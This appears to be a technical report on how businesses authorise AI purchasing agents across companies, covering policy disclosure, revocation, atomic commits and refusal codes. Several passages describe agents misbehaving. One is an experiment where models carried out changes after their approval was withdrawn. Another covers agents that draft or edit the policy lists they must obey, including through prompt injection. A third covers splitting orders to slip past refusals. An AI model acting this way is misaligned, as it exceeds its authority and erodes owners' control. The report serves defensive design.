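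The eight pairs cover only six ideas (organisation, given name, family name, nickname, title and logo) because FOAF has two spellings each for given name and family name, and both were counted. At least one pair is doubtful, since "title" in FOAF is a form of address such as "Dr", while in a vCard it is a job title. The matching program gave this pair a high score because the words are the same, which is also how the "Priority 1" ticket went wrong earlier. Raising the threshold would not reliably fix this, and it would make the program miss more real matches.

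Server 1's rule depended on gender, but the vCard data had no field for it. The researchers assumed that every nickname began with "M_" or "F_" and rewrote the rule to test the prefix. That was enough for a demonstration, but anyone who could choose a nickname could pass the check. A manufacturer and a supplier should therefore have a person review any matches that software suggests.

#### Policies that a company cannot show

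Ulicny and colleagues left secret policies out of their study. They illustrate why a policy might need to be secret with a university that lets admitted students register on a bulletin board. Applicants who knew the rule could find out whether they had been admitted by trying to register before the official announcement. VIStology points out that the problem is particularly serious for military coalitions, whose policies are often classified. The study was done under a US Army contract, so the arrangement it tested may not suit some of its intended users.

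The researchers also assumed that the two sides were equals and did not consider which of several acceptable terms each side would prefer. They report no measurements of speed or scale. Their study shows that two servers can exchange policies and enforce the result, but provides little evidence of how well this would work with realistic rules.

### The requester justifies the action with signed statements

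A company may be willing to reveal the part of its policy that bears on one action, but not the rest. *JustAct* (Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen, 2025), a framework from the University of Amsterdam, works this way. It requires whoever wants to act to collect enough policy information to prove that the action is permitted.

The framework has three main parts:

- A statement is a message in which one party asserts facts or rules, such as "the hospital authorises Amy to read this file". Each statement identifies its author. Across a real network, a digital signature would prove who that was.
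- An agreement is a statement that all the parties currently accept as a basis for action. It contains the shared rules, such as whose authorization an action needs.
- An action names the party that acts, the agreement it relies on, and any other statements that it uses as evidence.

An action is permitted if it passes three tests:

| Test | What it requires | How a parts order could fail |
|---|---|---|
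| Valid | The rules and facts in the evidence, taken together, do not produce an error | Delivery takes nine days and the manufacturer's rule allows five |
| Sourced | The named authors really made all the statements | The agent invented the supplier's authorization |
| Based | The evidence includes an agreement that is in force | The agent relied on last year's contract |

For the parts order, the manufacturer's agent would bundle the two companies' framework agreement with statements of the manufacturer's limits and the supplier's terms. The supplier's software, or an auditor a year later, could then test the whole bundle without access to the manufacturer's systems.

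The acting party chooses which statements to include and can leave out inconvenient ones, so a veto works only if that party cannot avoid it. One way is to write the requirement into the agreement, which every bundle must contain. Another is to put the condition in the same statement as something the acting party needs. If the supplier states its price and its seven-day rule together, the manufacturer's agent cannot use the price without accepting the rule.

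#### The hospital data case

Esterhuyse and colleagues tested the framework by rebuilding Brane, a system that processes medical data across several organisations. Their scenarios use two real Dutch institutions, the St. Antonius hospital and the research organisation SURF, but the events and people are fictional. In the main scenario, a data scientist called Amy wants to know how many patients the hospital has.

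The initial agreement says that anyone who reads data needs authorization from every organisation that controls it. The same requirement applies to results computed from the data. The scenario then goes as follows:

1. SURF provides a program that counts entries.
2. Amy makes a statement that defines a task, which is to run SURF's program on the hospital's patient records.
3. The hospital states that it controls the records.
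4. The records are very sensitive, so the hospital decides to run the task itself and issues the necessary authorization.
5. It runs the task, using the agreement and the statements from SURF, Amy and itself as evidence. The action passes all three tests.
6. Amy now wants to read the result. Because it comes from patient records, she needs the hospital's authorization. She can't write this herself, since the system automatically attaches her name to anything she states.
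7. The hospital decides that a bare count is not sensitive and authorises her to read it.

Another participant, Dan, also claims to control the patient records. His claim has no effect, because nobody needs his statement and everyone leaves it out of their evidence.

The hospital never explains why it thinks the count is harmless. It publishes only its decision, as in the original Brane. JustAct also lets it publish some of its reasoning. In a later scenario, the hospital states a general rule that lets organisations it highly trusts authorise certain tasks on its behalf. SURF can then use the rule to justify reading patient data without waiting for the hospital to answer. Work could therefore continue while the hospital's system was down, which would help with the availability problem that failing closed creates.

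More detailed rules reveal more information. One of the hospital's statements makes access depend on patients' consent and lists three patients by name. SURF has to see the names to prove that its action is permitted, and anyone who audits the action has to see them too. JustAct has no rule to stop SURF from forwarding the statement to Dan. The hospital could avoid revealing the names by stating only that it has "sufficient consent", but then an auditor could not check the individual consents.

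#### Why nobody can refute a permission later

Let c be the record of everything the parties have stated, done and agreed, and let a be an action. Then:

permitted(c, a) = valid(a) ∧ sourced(c, a) ∧ based(c, a)

The first test depends only on the evidence, so a later statement forbidding the action does not change its result. The second test's result does not change either, because a statement stays in the record once somebody has made it.

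Only the third test can change, because the parties may replace their agreements. Esterhuyse and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that a permitted action stays permitted however much the record grows, provided its agreement remains in force. If the parties replace that agreement, auditors still judge past actions by the agreement that applied at the time.

This is useful to a company that acts on someone else's permission. The manufacturer can save its evidence when it places the order and know that any honest auditor will reach the same conclusion. It doesn't need to know about every other statement in the system, and a statement that turns up later can't make the order a violation.

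#### What this costs when someone withdraws consent

The same property makes permissions hard to withdraw. Suppose the hospital wants to stop letting Amy read the count. It cannot delete its authorization, and if it states that the authorization no longer applies, Amy can leave that statement out of her evidence and keep using the authorization as long as the agreement is in force.

To take it back, the hospital needs all the parties to adopt a changed agreement together. The participants negotiate such a change in the last scenario, after SURF regrets having offered its program without conditions, and the new agreement gives SURF a say over the program's use. An administrator in that scenario also suspects a leak and removes every agreement, which stops all permitted actions, even those unrelated to the leak, until the administrator restores the agreement.

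The problem is most serious for personal data. Under the GDPR, people may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal does not make earlier uses of the data unlawful, so JustAct's treatment of past actions fits the law well. Its treatment of future actions does not, because a patient who changes their mind should not have to persuade several institutions to amend a contract.

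A designer can limit the damage by making each authorization narrow, for example by naming one order or one use of a file. Esterhuyse and colleagues also suggest a version in which each action carries proof that a designated authority approved its agreement for that particular time. Nobody could revoke such an approval either, but it would soon expire. If consent must end immediately, the companies would need a separate check just before the action.

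#### Other limits of JustAct

JustAct can forbid an action but cannot require one by a deadline. It could forbid the supplier from accepting an order without promising delivery in five days, but it could not treat a failure to deliver as a violation. Finding the right combination of statements may also take a lot of computation, and Esterhuyse and colleagues did not measure how much. Their prototype uses shared central storage and logs forbidden actions for auditors instead of blocking them, so a supplier would need a gateway to test the evidence before accepting an order.

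Cryptography may eventually reduce how much companies have to disclose. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, could convince the supplier that an order satisfies the manufacturer's policy without revealing the policy. Esterhuyse and colleagues consider this promising, but note that expressing policies in a suitable form takes effort and that the cryptography slows each audit.

### Both companies sign one agreement

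Companies that trade regularly can settle the terms once and have software enforce them. Dataspaces, networks of organisations that share data under machine-readable contracts, already work like this. Each organisation runs a connector, a program that negotiates contracts and allows or blocks data transfers. The contracts use the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a vocabulary for permissions, prohibitions and duties.

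In an ordinary dataspace, the connector decides whether a transfer may happen but does not inspect the data. In *Subjects, Not Authors*, Lee and Lee (2026) of the Korea Trade Network argue that this is not enough for AI agents, which can combine tools in ways that nobody listed in the contract. They propose judging every action an agent takes against the existing contract. A rival proposal from the dataspace industry would check an agent's credential once, when the agent joins.

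Their example is an agent that reads certificates of origin, customs documents that show where goods were made. The contract lets the agent read trade facts and quantities for customs clearance, and requires software to remove the names of the exporter, recipient and producer. A request for the declared value passes if the purpose is to clear a shipment but fails if it is market research, even though the agent, contract and data are the same. A single check at admission could not distinguish these requests.

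The companies reveal only the terms they put into the contract. The manufacturer could agree to a maximum order of €10,000 without saying that its agent may spend twice that elsewhere.

#### Whose terms the contract contains

Two signatures do not guarantee that the contract reflects both organisations' policies. Lee and Lee ran 12 test negotiations on a widely used connector. In four of them, the consumer (the organisation that wanted the data) asked for wider permissions than the provider had published, and in one it asked for narrower permissions. In all five cases, the provider's connector accepted the request but sent back a contract with its published terms. The consumer's connector detected the difference and did not sign.

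This protects well against a consumer that tries to give itself extra rights, but it also keeps a consumer with stricter rules from adding them to the contract. In a further test, the provider widened its terms, and a consumer that quoted the old offer received the new terms. A company that signs such a contract should therefore compare the final text with the one its staff approved, and keep enforcing any of its own rules that the contract leaves out.

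The contract's vocabulary can also be too limited. The connector initially rejected a duty to remove a specified class of fields because its standard terms did not include such a duty. Lee and Lee had to write two new files and add 18 lines to existing ones. A manufacturer and a supplier would probably need similar extensions for terms such as delivery times.

#### How well software can enforce the contract

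Lee and Lee compared two ways of enforcing the duty to remove names. Names reached the language model in all 105 test cases when the duty appeared only in the model's instructions, and in none when software at the boundary removed the fields that held them. But the software failed in all seven measurable cases where a name appeared elsewhere, such as in free text. A contract can therefore protect the fields it specifies while leaving the same information exposed in a comment box.

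Checking the contract before every action added about 20 milliseconds to each tool call, or about one second to a plan with 50 steps. This delay is acceptable for parts orders but might not be for an agent that makes thousands of small requests. Lee and Lee tested the check of fields and purposes in separate software. It does not yet run inside the connector, so a company could not simply switch it on.

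#### Agents that write the policy

Lee and Lee's main warning is that an agent should be subject to policy but should never write it. Companies have started to use agents to draft policies and to map old databases to shared vocabularies. If the same agents, or others like them, then have to follow those policies, they are helping to write their own rules. This can go wrong even if the agent isn't malicious, for example if a database it reads while drafting contains a prompt injection.

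Lee and Lee's first safeguard is that an agent cannot publish without a person's approval. Each approval applies to one exact draft, works once and soon expires, and the agent has no access to the service that issues it. This prevents an agent from publishing a policy on its own, but not from writing something harmful that a tired reviewer approves.

A second safeguard is to send risky changes to two reviewers, which requires software that can recognise such changes. Lee and Lee tested this with 90 edits to their example contract and worked out the effect of each edit on 344,512 possible requests. The contract protects "identity" fields, which are defined in a separate list. The most worrying edits were six that changed only this list and left the policy's text alone, for example by reclassifying the recipient's name as a public trade fact. One such reclassification allowed 80 requests that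 the software had previously refused. A program that compared only the old and new policy text missed all six edits.

The parts order has the same weakness. The manufacturer's agent may buy only for purposes on an agreed list, such as production stock. If the agent can edit that list, it can make a forbidden purchase acceptable without changing the policy. Lists and definitions that a policy refers to therefore need the same approval as the policy. The same applies to signed limits and to JustAct's statements if agents draft them.

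The 90 edits were deliberately constructed, so they show that such changes can work but not how often they occur. The second safeguard depends on human reviewers noticing a harmful edit once the software has flagged it, which Lee and Lee did not test.

### Choosing an arrangement

The arrangements compare as follows for the parts order:

| Arrangement | Manufacturer reveals | Supplier reveals | What the manufacturer has to trust when the order is decided |
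|---|---|---|---|
| Private enforcement | The order and a yes or no | Its offer and a yes or no | Its own software |
| Signed limits (ADR 0008) | Its limits for this request | A short public summary and a yes or no | The supplier's software, unless the manufacturer also checks the final terms |
| Full exchange | Its whole policy | Its whole policy | That the supplier's copy is complete and up to date |
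| Justification (JustAct) | The statements that the order needs | The statements that the order needs | That the statements are true and the agreement is current |
| Signed agreement | The agreed terms | The agreed terms | Whoever runs the check, usually the supplier |

For two companies with a standing contract, a sensible default is to combine a signed agreement with private enforcement. The agreement should cover what both companies need to know, such as which agents may place orders, which purposes are acceptable and whether "five days" means working days. Each company can keep its spending limits and capacity rules private and apply them to the final terms of each order. This requires one more message than a check that runs only at the supplier, but each company can enforce its own rules without depending on the other.

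Signed limits are worth adding if the agents waste time on offers the other side will refuse. They are also worth sending with personal data, because the recipient needs to know which restrictions apply. A full exchange of policies is reasonable when the policies are short and not confidential, as they might be for two public bodies that already publish their rules. It is a poor choice for companies that negotiate prices with each other.

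A justification like JustAct's is most useful when an outsider has to verify the decision later, or when data passes through several organisations that each know only part of the policy. The framework is still a research prototype, so a company that needs something this year could borrow its main idea by storing the signed statements that justify each order.

Sometimes a large supplier will insist on running the only check and treat an order as binding as soon as its software accepts it. The manufacturer should then have its agent ask for a quote first and order only on terms that the manufacturer's own software has approved. If the supplier doesn't offer firm quotes, the manufacturer should limit the agent to orders for which it could tolerate a late delivery or a higher price.

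## Keeping both permissions valid until the action takes effect

A policy check shows only that an order was acceptable when the check ran. Before the order takes effect, either company may change its policy or suspend its agent, and the supplier may sell the parts to someone else. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

Suppose the manufacturer's agent orders 300 parts for €9,000, with delivery in four days. Only the supplier's software checks the order, using limits that the manufacturer signed for its agent.

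| Time | Event | Would the order pass a fresh check? |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The manufacturer signs the limits, which expire at 14:15 | Yes |
| 14:01 | The supplier's software checks both companies' rules and the stock, then puts the order in a queue | Yes |
| 14:03 | The manufacturer's finance department stops all orders above €5,000 | No, the manufacturer forbids it |
| 14:04 | Another customer buys most of the parts | No, and the supplier can't fill it either |
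| 14:05 | The supplier's ordering system takes the order from the queue and accepts it | No |

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) discusses a similar failure that the security organisation OWASP calls Workflow Authorization Drift. For example, a purchasing agent gets approval, the user's spending limit then falls, and the purchase goes through on the old approval.

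Failures of this kind have occurred in real products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products had fixed. In five of them, an approval remained in force after something it depended on had changed. One product, OpenClaw, ran a queued action after its operator had tightened the policy. Thirteen of the 17 flaws concern OpenClaw, so the collection gives little indication of how common the problem is.

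### Why the agent should not do the rechecking

The simplest remedy would be to tell the agent to confirm that its approval still holds. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five language models on 18 office-style tasks. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The model either received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status.

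| Model | Unauthorised changes with no signal | With a notice | With a status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because its provider's safety filter refused some runs. The stronger models nearly always obeyed a notice, but only GPT-5.6 Sol used the status tool consistently. Notices are therefore worth sending, but they can't replace a check in the ordering system, because an approval can lapse after the agent last checks it.

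### How ADR 0008 handles policy changes

Under Microsoft's ADR 0008, a new restriction applies from the next call, so that an old copy of the policy can't allow an action that is now forbidden. A relaxation can wait until cached copies expire, because the delay only means that some newly permitted orders fail for a few more minutes.

The supplier publishes a version number with the summary of its policy, and the manufacturer's software may cache the summary for 300 seconds by default. When the supplier adds a restriction, it also raises the minimum version it accepts. If the manufacturer's agent then calls with an older version, the supplier's software returns an error (HTTP code 412), and the agent has to fetch the new summary before trying again.

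This requires the supplier to recognise which changes are restrictions, and that can depend on the partner. For example, a supplier that starts processing data in another country might see this as removing a restriction and not raise the minimum version. A manufacturer that forbids that country could then keep using the old summary for up to 300 seconds. The supplier's software should still refuse the request if the manufacturer's signed limits list the allowed countries, but the manufacturer may already have sent the data in the request. It is safer for the supplier to raise the minimum version after any change that might make a partner refuse.

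### Working out the exposure

The version numbers cover only the supplier's policy. The manufacturer's signed limits carry no version, and they expire at the same time as the agent's identity token. Microsoft's *ADR 0007* (2026) sets that token's life at 15 minutes and lets partners cache an organisation's public keys for five. Together, the two designs give these maximum delays before a change affects new calls:

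| Change | What can be out of date | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier adds a restriction | Nothing that decides the order, because the supplier's software applies its current policy | None |
| Supplier relaxes a rule | The manufacturer's copy of the summary | 300 seconds |
| Manufacturer adds a restriction | The signed limits | 900 seconds |
| Manufacturer suspends its agent | The agent's identity token | 900 seconds |
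| Manufacturer withdraws a stolen signing key | The supplier's copy of the keys | 300 seconds |

The 900 seconds is the worst case, when the manufacturer signs the limits just before changing its policy. If the agent renews them every 15 minutes and the policy changes at a random moment, the old limits last another seven and a half minutes on average.

The time between the supplier's check and the acceptance comes on top of this. If L is the remaining life of the limits and D is the delay after the check, the manufacturer is exposed for up to:

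W = L + D

With L = 15 minutes and the four-minute queue in the example, W is 19 minutes. An agent that sends a €9,000 order every three minutes could commit the manufacturer to about €45,000 under limits the manufacturer has already withdrawn.

A gateway at the manufacturer that applies the current policy to outgoing requests would stop most of these orders immediately. It can't stop an order that has already left, or an attacker who has copied the agent's credentials and contacts the supplier by another route.

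### Closing the 15-minute window

The most reliable remedy is the final check recommended earlier, in which the manufacturer's software signs the supplier's exact terms only if the manufacturer's current policy permits them. Old limits alone then cannot bind the manufacturer. A permission could still become invalid in the short time between this signature and the order taking effect.

If the supplier insists on making the only check, the manufacturer can still reduce the exposure:

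- It can sign limits that last one minute instead of 15. The agent then has to renew them more often.
- It can put the order number in the limits, so that they cover one order and not every order in the next 15 minutes.
- It can add a policy version to the limits and publish its own minimum version, which the supplier looks up before accepting. If the lookup fails, the supplier should refuse the order.

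Microsoft also describes a revocation list that the supplier checks each time it verifies a token. The list identifies signing keys, not agents, so a manufacturer that signs all its agents' tokens with one key can't use the list to suspend a single agent.

The manufacturer could also message the supplier as soon as something changes. Microsoft leaves such messages to a later version of ADR 0008, but standards for them exist. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved final versions of the Shared Signals Framework and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which let one system notify another of a security event. The use cases in the OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) cover revoked sessions, changed credentials and changes in whether a device meets security rules. They do not include a lower spending limit, so the two companies would have to agree on how to signal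 one.

These messages usually arrive quickly, but their timing isn't guaranteed. Microsoft aims for a near-immediate response in its own sign-in service but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. A 15-minute delay is no better than waiting for the token to expire.

### Checking and acting in a single step

Even when the ordering system checks just before the action, something can change between the check and the action. To prevent this, the system has to check and write in one database transaction. This is straightforward if one company holds both the permission and the resource, but harder for the parts order, because the manufacturer's permission and the supplier's stock are in different companies' databases.

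Santos-Grueiro tested several ways of handling this, using separate approval and ticket services. The test ran each combination of method and timing 15 times, and the result for a given combination never varied.

| Method | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn after the check |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Change goes through | Change goes through |
| Check only that the ticket is unchanged | Change goes through | Change goes through |
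| Look up both services again before writing | Stopped | Change goes through |
| Single-use reservation | Stopped | Stopped |

The reservation is a short-lived, signed permission for one exact change. For the parts order, the manufacturer's approval service would check its current policy and issue a permission to accept this order at this price and delivery time. The permission would be valid for one use within the next second. The supplier's system would use up the permission in the same transaction that accepts the order.

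The manufacturer can't withdraw a reservation after issuing it, so some exposure remains. If the reservation lasts τ seconds and each company's clock is accurate to within ε seconds, the supplier can use it for at most τ + 2ε seconds. With a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, the limit is 1.002 seconds instead of 900.

Reservations that are too short cause needless failures. With 16 requests running at once on cloud machines in the same data-centre zone, about 96% finished within 100 milliseconds and almost all within 300. Two companies connected over the internet would need longer because their machines would be farther apart. When requests came one at a time, the whole process, including the reservation, typically took about 50 milliseconds.

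A reservation should also depend on as few facts as possible. Of 16 competing requests to change the same ticket, only one succeeded, because each reservation included the ticket's version number and the first change made the other reservations obsolete. If the supplier tied each reservation to the version of its whole stock record, any sale to another customer would cancel the manufacturer's order, even with thousands of parts left.

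The permission and the other facts must also concern the same version of the order. Suppose the manufacturer approves an offer with four-day delivery, the supplier changes it to five days, and the manufacturer approves the new offer but then withdraws that approval. The approval of the old offer is still in force and the five-day offer is still current, so a program that checks these two facts separately will find that both are true. The check must fail, because no approval for five-day delivery is in force.

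### Two-phase commit

A single-use reservation keeps one company's permission valid. The parts order also needs money from the manufacturer and stock from the supplier, and neither company wants to commit its share unless the other does. Two-phase commit is the classic solution to this problem in databases. *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) explains how it works and why it can get stuck. A program called the transaction manager coordinates the decision whether to commit.

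For the parts order, the steps could be:

1. The manufacturer's system checks its policy, sets aside €9,000 and tells the coordinator that it is prepared.
2. The coordinator asks the supplier's system to prepare.
3. The supplier's system checks its own policy, reserves 300 parts and replies that it is prepared.
4. The coordinator records the decision to commit and tells both companies. If either company refuses or takes too long to prepare, the coordinator tells both to abort.

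Each company can withdraw until it says it is prepared. After that, it has to accept the coordinator's decision, so its last policy check belongs in the prepare step. If the manufacturer stops large orders one second after saying it is prepared, this order can still go through.

The protocol blocks if the coordinator fails after both companies have prepared. Neither company knows whether the coordinator decided to commit, so the manufacturer can't spend the €9,000 and the supplier can't sell the parts. A timeout doesn't solve this, because if the supplier releases the parts after an hour but the manufacturer has already received the message to commit, the manufacturer owes money for parts that the supplier may have sold to someone else.

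Gray and Lamport's Paxos Commit avoids the problem by using several coordinators, and it continues as long as a majority of them work. It needs 2F + 1 coordinators to survive F failures, so it needs three to survive one. The manufacturer and the supplier could run one each, but a third party would have to run the other. If one company ran two, an outage there could disable both and leave no majority. The method assumes that a failed computer simply stops and remembers its state when it restarts. It doesn't protect against a supplier that falsely says it has reserved parts.

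### A commitment without a shared coordinator

*From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) proposes a procedure that gives the seller the final decision. Its design, Talea, rechecks each company's authority in the same transaction that commits that company's resources. In the paper's example, an airline needs rooms for stranded passengers and a hotel offers 120 rooms at 600 UAE dirhams each.

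1. The hotel makes an exact offer, which includes all possible charges and a deadline for the hotel's own decision.
2. In one transaction, the airline's software checks that its agent may accept, reserves 72,000 dirhams and records its acceptance.
3. In another transaction, the hotel's software checks its own authority and its free rooms. It then either confirms and allocates the rooms or permanently closes the offer.
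4. The airline records the money as committed if the hotel confirms, and releases it if the hotel closes the offer.

The airline may accept an offer only if the budget B covers the money already committed (C), the money reserved for other offers (R) and the most that this offer could cost (E):

C + R + E ≤ B

The check and the reservation have to happen in one step. If the airline had 100,000 dirhams left and two agents each checked the balance before either reserved anything, they could accept offers for 72,000 and 58,000, which together exceed the balance.

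If the hotel stops responding, the airline keeps its money reserved even after the deadline, because the hotel may have confirmed in time but its message may be late. This is the blocking problem again, and Eberhardt and Habiba accept it in exchange for safety. Each company therefore needs a durable record of unfinished exchanges.

The airline's authority could also change between its acceptance and the hotel's decision. The procedure gives the airline no way to withdraw on its own, so it stays bound if the hotel confirms before the deadline. A manufacturer using the procedure should insist on a short deadline, perhaps a few minutes for standard parts.

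Eberhardt and Habiba tested the rules with a program that explored every reachable state of a simplified model with two deals. The three versions they ran had 448, 448 and 576 states, and none broke the safety rules. When they removed the budget or room check, the companies could promise more than they had. When they released the money after a timeout, a confirmed booking could lose its funding. In separate checks of its interfaces, the software rejected all 13 altered authorisations.

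These tests support the logic of the rules, but they are not evidence about a working system. The model used fixed amounts and left out digital signatures. The messaging part of Talea runs in a sandbox, but nobody has built the gateways that would check authority and reserve resources. The safety proofs also assume that both companies run honest gateways and that no other program can sell the same rooms.

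### When an action can't be undone

Reservations work because a company can release them. Once the supplier has cut metal to the manufacturer's design, aborting won't restore the material. The companies then need compensation, a new action that offsets the first as far as possible, such as a return and refund. Compensation rarely undoes the first action completely, since someone has to pay for transport and wasted work.

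Compensation is a joint action, so it needs both companies' permission. If a manufacturer suspends its purchasing agent after a bad order, the agent can no longer cancel that order. The contract should therefore specify who else may cancel, how late they may do so and what it costs. Talea accounts for this cost in advance by including cancellation charges in the maximum exposure. If the software can't calculate a maximum, the agent must involve a person before accepting the offer.

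No compensating action can undo a disclosure. The manufacturer can ask the supplier to delete an engineer's phone number, but it can't make the supplier's staff forget it. A sensible design therefore makes reversible reservations first and delays disclosure, production and payment until both companies have committed.

### Actions that take hours or days

Suppose the supplier makes the 300 parts over four days while sending the manufacturer's agent a live feed of production data. On the second day, the manufacturer suspends the agent. The supplier should probably finish the parts, because half a batch is useless, but it should stop the feed at once.

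Under ADR 0008, a call keeps the policy that applied when it began. If the call outlasts the policy's cache time, the supplier may refuse to continue it and return a "policy_expired" error. The agent must then authenticate and pass the policy check again. With the default cache time, the supplier could recheck the feed every five minutes. Since this is optional, a manufacturer that depends on it should require it in the contract.

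Continuous authorization goes further by tying each pending step to the agent's current authority. Shajari gives an agent's authority a number, called an epoch, that increases whenever the authority changes. In one example, an agent queues a trade under epoch 41. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit and starts epoch 42, even though nobody has edited the policy. The software therefore rejects the queued trade and requires a new authorization.

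The epoch number changes only when the agent's authority changes. A shortage of stock would make an order impossible without changing the epoch, so the supplier still has to check the order's preconditions. Shajari tested a prototype with a simulated broker, and the prototype rejected outdated trades. For an order between companies, the supplier would also need a reliable way to learn the manufacturer's current epoch, which the test did not cover.

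Stopping work that has already started is harder than rejecting a queued step. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that an acknowledged cancellation doesn't prove that the work has stopped. An agent's token may be invalid and its program closed while a message in another company's queue can still turn a reservation into a purchase. They propose the following procedure:

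1. The organisation retires the agent's old authority, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it.
2. Every system that could still carry out the agent's work installs a fence, a rule that rejects anything arriving later under the old authority.
3. Each system accounts for the work it accepted before its fence and for messages still in transit.
4. The organisation declares the authority closed only when all the accounts agree. If any evidence is missing, the result is "indeterminate".

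The procedure does not affect work that has separate, valid authorization. If the supplier's agent serves two customers and one withdraws, the agent can continue working for the other.

Zhu and Wang ran 17 scripted tests, and all gave the expected result. Work already scheduled still took effect when the software only sent a cancellation or only retired the authority. Adding a fence stopped it, including after a restart. The tests used no real outside services, and the method can't confirm closure if a partner's system offers no fence, expiry or reliable status report.

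Whether to stop or finish an action depends on which would do more harm. Stopping is usually right for data access, repeated payments and anything a compromised agent may have started, because the damage grows with time. Finishing is often better when a partial result would be useless or dangerous, provided that the supplier starts nothing new. The companies should agree in their contract which types of action to stop or finish and who pays for unfinished work, because they are likely to disagree once production has begun.

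## Reporting a refusal and deciding what the refused agent may do next

After a refusal, the manufacturer's agent has to stop, change the terms, wait or ask a person. If the reply is only "no", the agent has to guess which. It may send the same forbidden order hundreds of times, or abandon an order that would have succeeded the next morning. A refusal should therefore include its cause, and the two companies should agree in advance what an agent may do for each cause.

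### Causes and permitted next steps

| Cause | What the agent may do next | Retry limit |
|---|---|---|
| The requesting organisation's policy forbids the action | Change the terms if its own gateway names terms that would pass; otherwise stop | Never the same terms; three new proposals |
| The performing organisation's policy forbids the action | Change the terms if the refusal names a term to change; otherwise stop | Never the same terms; three new proposals |
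| Policy conflict | Ask a person | None until someone changes a policy or approves an exception |
| Unmet precondition | Wait and retry | Once at the time the performing organisation gives, or once a day for three days |
| Disabled agent | Stop and notify the agent's own organisation | None until that organisation enables the agent again |
| Approval needed | Ask a person | Once, after approval, on exactly the approved terms |
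| No answer | Wait and retry under the same order number | Three times, with a longer wait each time, then ask a person |

The retry limits are judgement calls, and companies that exchange thousands of orders a day may want different ones. For the parts order, the table gives these results:

| Order | Cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| €9,000, supplier offers nine days | Manufacturer's policy forbids it | Ask for delivery within five days |
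| €12,000 in four days | Policy conflict | Ask a person about an exception |
| €18,000 in four days | Supplier's policy forbids it | Stop, or order less if fewer parts will do |
| €25,000 in four days | Both policies forbid it | Stop, or order less if fewer parts will do |
| €9,000 in four days, but only 200 of 300 parts in stock | Unmet precondition | Wait for new stock |
| €9,000 in four days, agent suspended that morning | Disabled agent | Stop |
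| €9,000 in four days, supplier's policy software is down | No answer | Wait and retry |

The refusal of the €12,000 order is the easiest to misreport. If the supplier's software reports only that four days is too soon, the agent may use up its proposals on other delivery times, none of which can succeed. When each company keeps its limits private, the order should therefore go to a person after three failed proposals, as a probable conflict between those limits.

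A refused agent must not "change the terms" by splitting the order into smaller ones. The risk that it will is another reason for the supplier to limit the total value of recent orders.

When a refusal has several causes, the supplier should report the one that is hardest to remove. Otherwise the agent may wait a week for stock and only then learn that the supplier's policy forbids the order. Checking the policy before the stock also keeps an agent that isn't allowed to buy a part from learning how many the supplier has.

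A missing answer may not be a refusal, since the supplier may have accepted the order but its reply may have been lost. The agent should first look up the order's status. Any retry should carry the same order number, so that the supplier's system can recognise the duplicate and does not sell 600 parts instead of 300.

*Autonomous Agents Coordination* (Dovier, Formisano and Pontelli, 2018) presents a planning language that can express such rules. Each action can include a rule for what to do after a conflict or a failure. In the paper's example, three agents try to set the same value at once. The agent with the lowest priority loses and retries after three steps. The other two have equal priority, so each follows its own rule, and one retries after two steps while the other gives up. If both had used the same delay, they would have collided again. A manufacturer with several purchasing agents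 competing for the last parts could give them different delays for the same reason.

### The four denial codes in ADR 0008

Microsoft's design has codes for four of the seven causes. The examples below assume the two companies have added price and delivery-time fields to the signed limits.

| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| agent_policy_deny | The calling organisation's policy forbids the request | €9,000 with delivery in nine days |
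| tool_policy_deny | The called organisation's policy forbids the request | €18,000 |
| policy_conflict | Each policy can be satisfied, but not both together | €12,000 |
| policy_unavailable | The software could not evaluate a policy, for example because of a timeout | Any order during an outage |

A refusal also contains a short message for people, a unique denial number and the time. Microsoft requires that the message not reveal details of the policy's rules.

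The conflict code takes more work to produce than the others. Software that tests one complete order against each policy finds only whether each policy allows that order. For the €12,000 order, it would find that the supplier's policy does not. To identify a conflict, it has to test other terms against both companies' limits, for example every delivery time from one to 30 days. Microsoft does not specify such a search, so two companies that use the code should agree on which terms the software may vary.

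The code field accepts only the four listed values, and none of them covers an unmet precondition, a disabled agent or a missing approval. Companies that want to report other causes have to change the software on both sides. The refusal also has no field for when to retry, although the "policy_expired" reply to a long-running call includes a waiting time in seconds.

The denial number lets staff investigate a refusal without exchanging their rules. For the €12,000 order, it could work like this:

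1. The supplier's software refuses the order and stores the full reason in its own log under a new denial number.
2. It sends the manufacturer the code, the number and a brief message such as "No delivery time satisfies both policies".
3. The manufacturer's software stores the number with its own record of the order.
4. A buyer at the manufacturer contacts the supplier's sales desk and quotes the number.
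5. Each of them looks up the refusal in their own company's log, and they discuss whether one company could make an exception.

The supplier's employee decides how much of the reason for the refusal to reveal, so the sales desk should first confirm that the caller works for the manufacturer. The refusal number should be random, because sequential numbers would let a partner work out how many orders the supplier had refused between two dates. If the supplier signs the refusal, the manufacturer can later prove that it received one.

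Staff can call each other about a few large orders a week, but a company with hundreds of refusals a day would need to sort them by code and look for rules that cause many of them.

### Rejected and paused tasks in A2A

The A2A messaging protocol treats each piece of work as a task with a state. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) lists nine states, four of which are final: completed, failed, cancelled and rejected. In two others, the task is paused because the agent needs authorization or more input.

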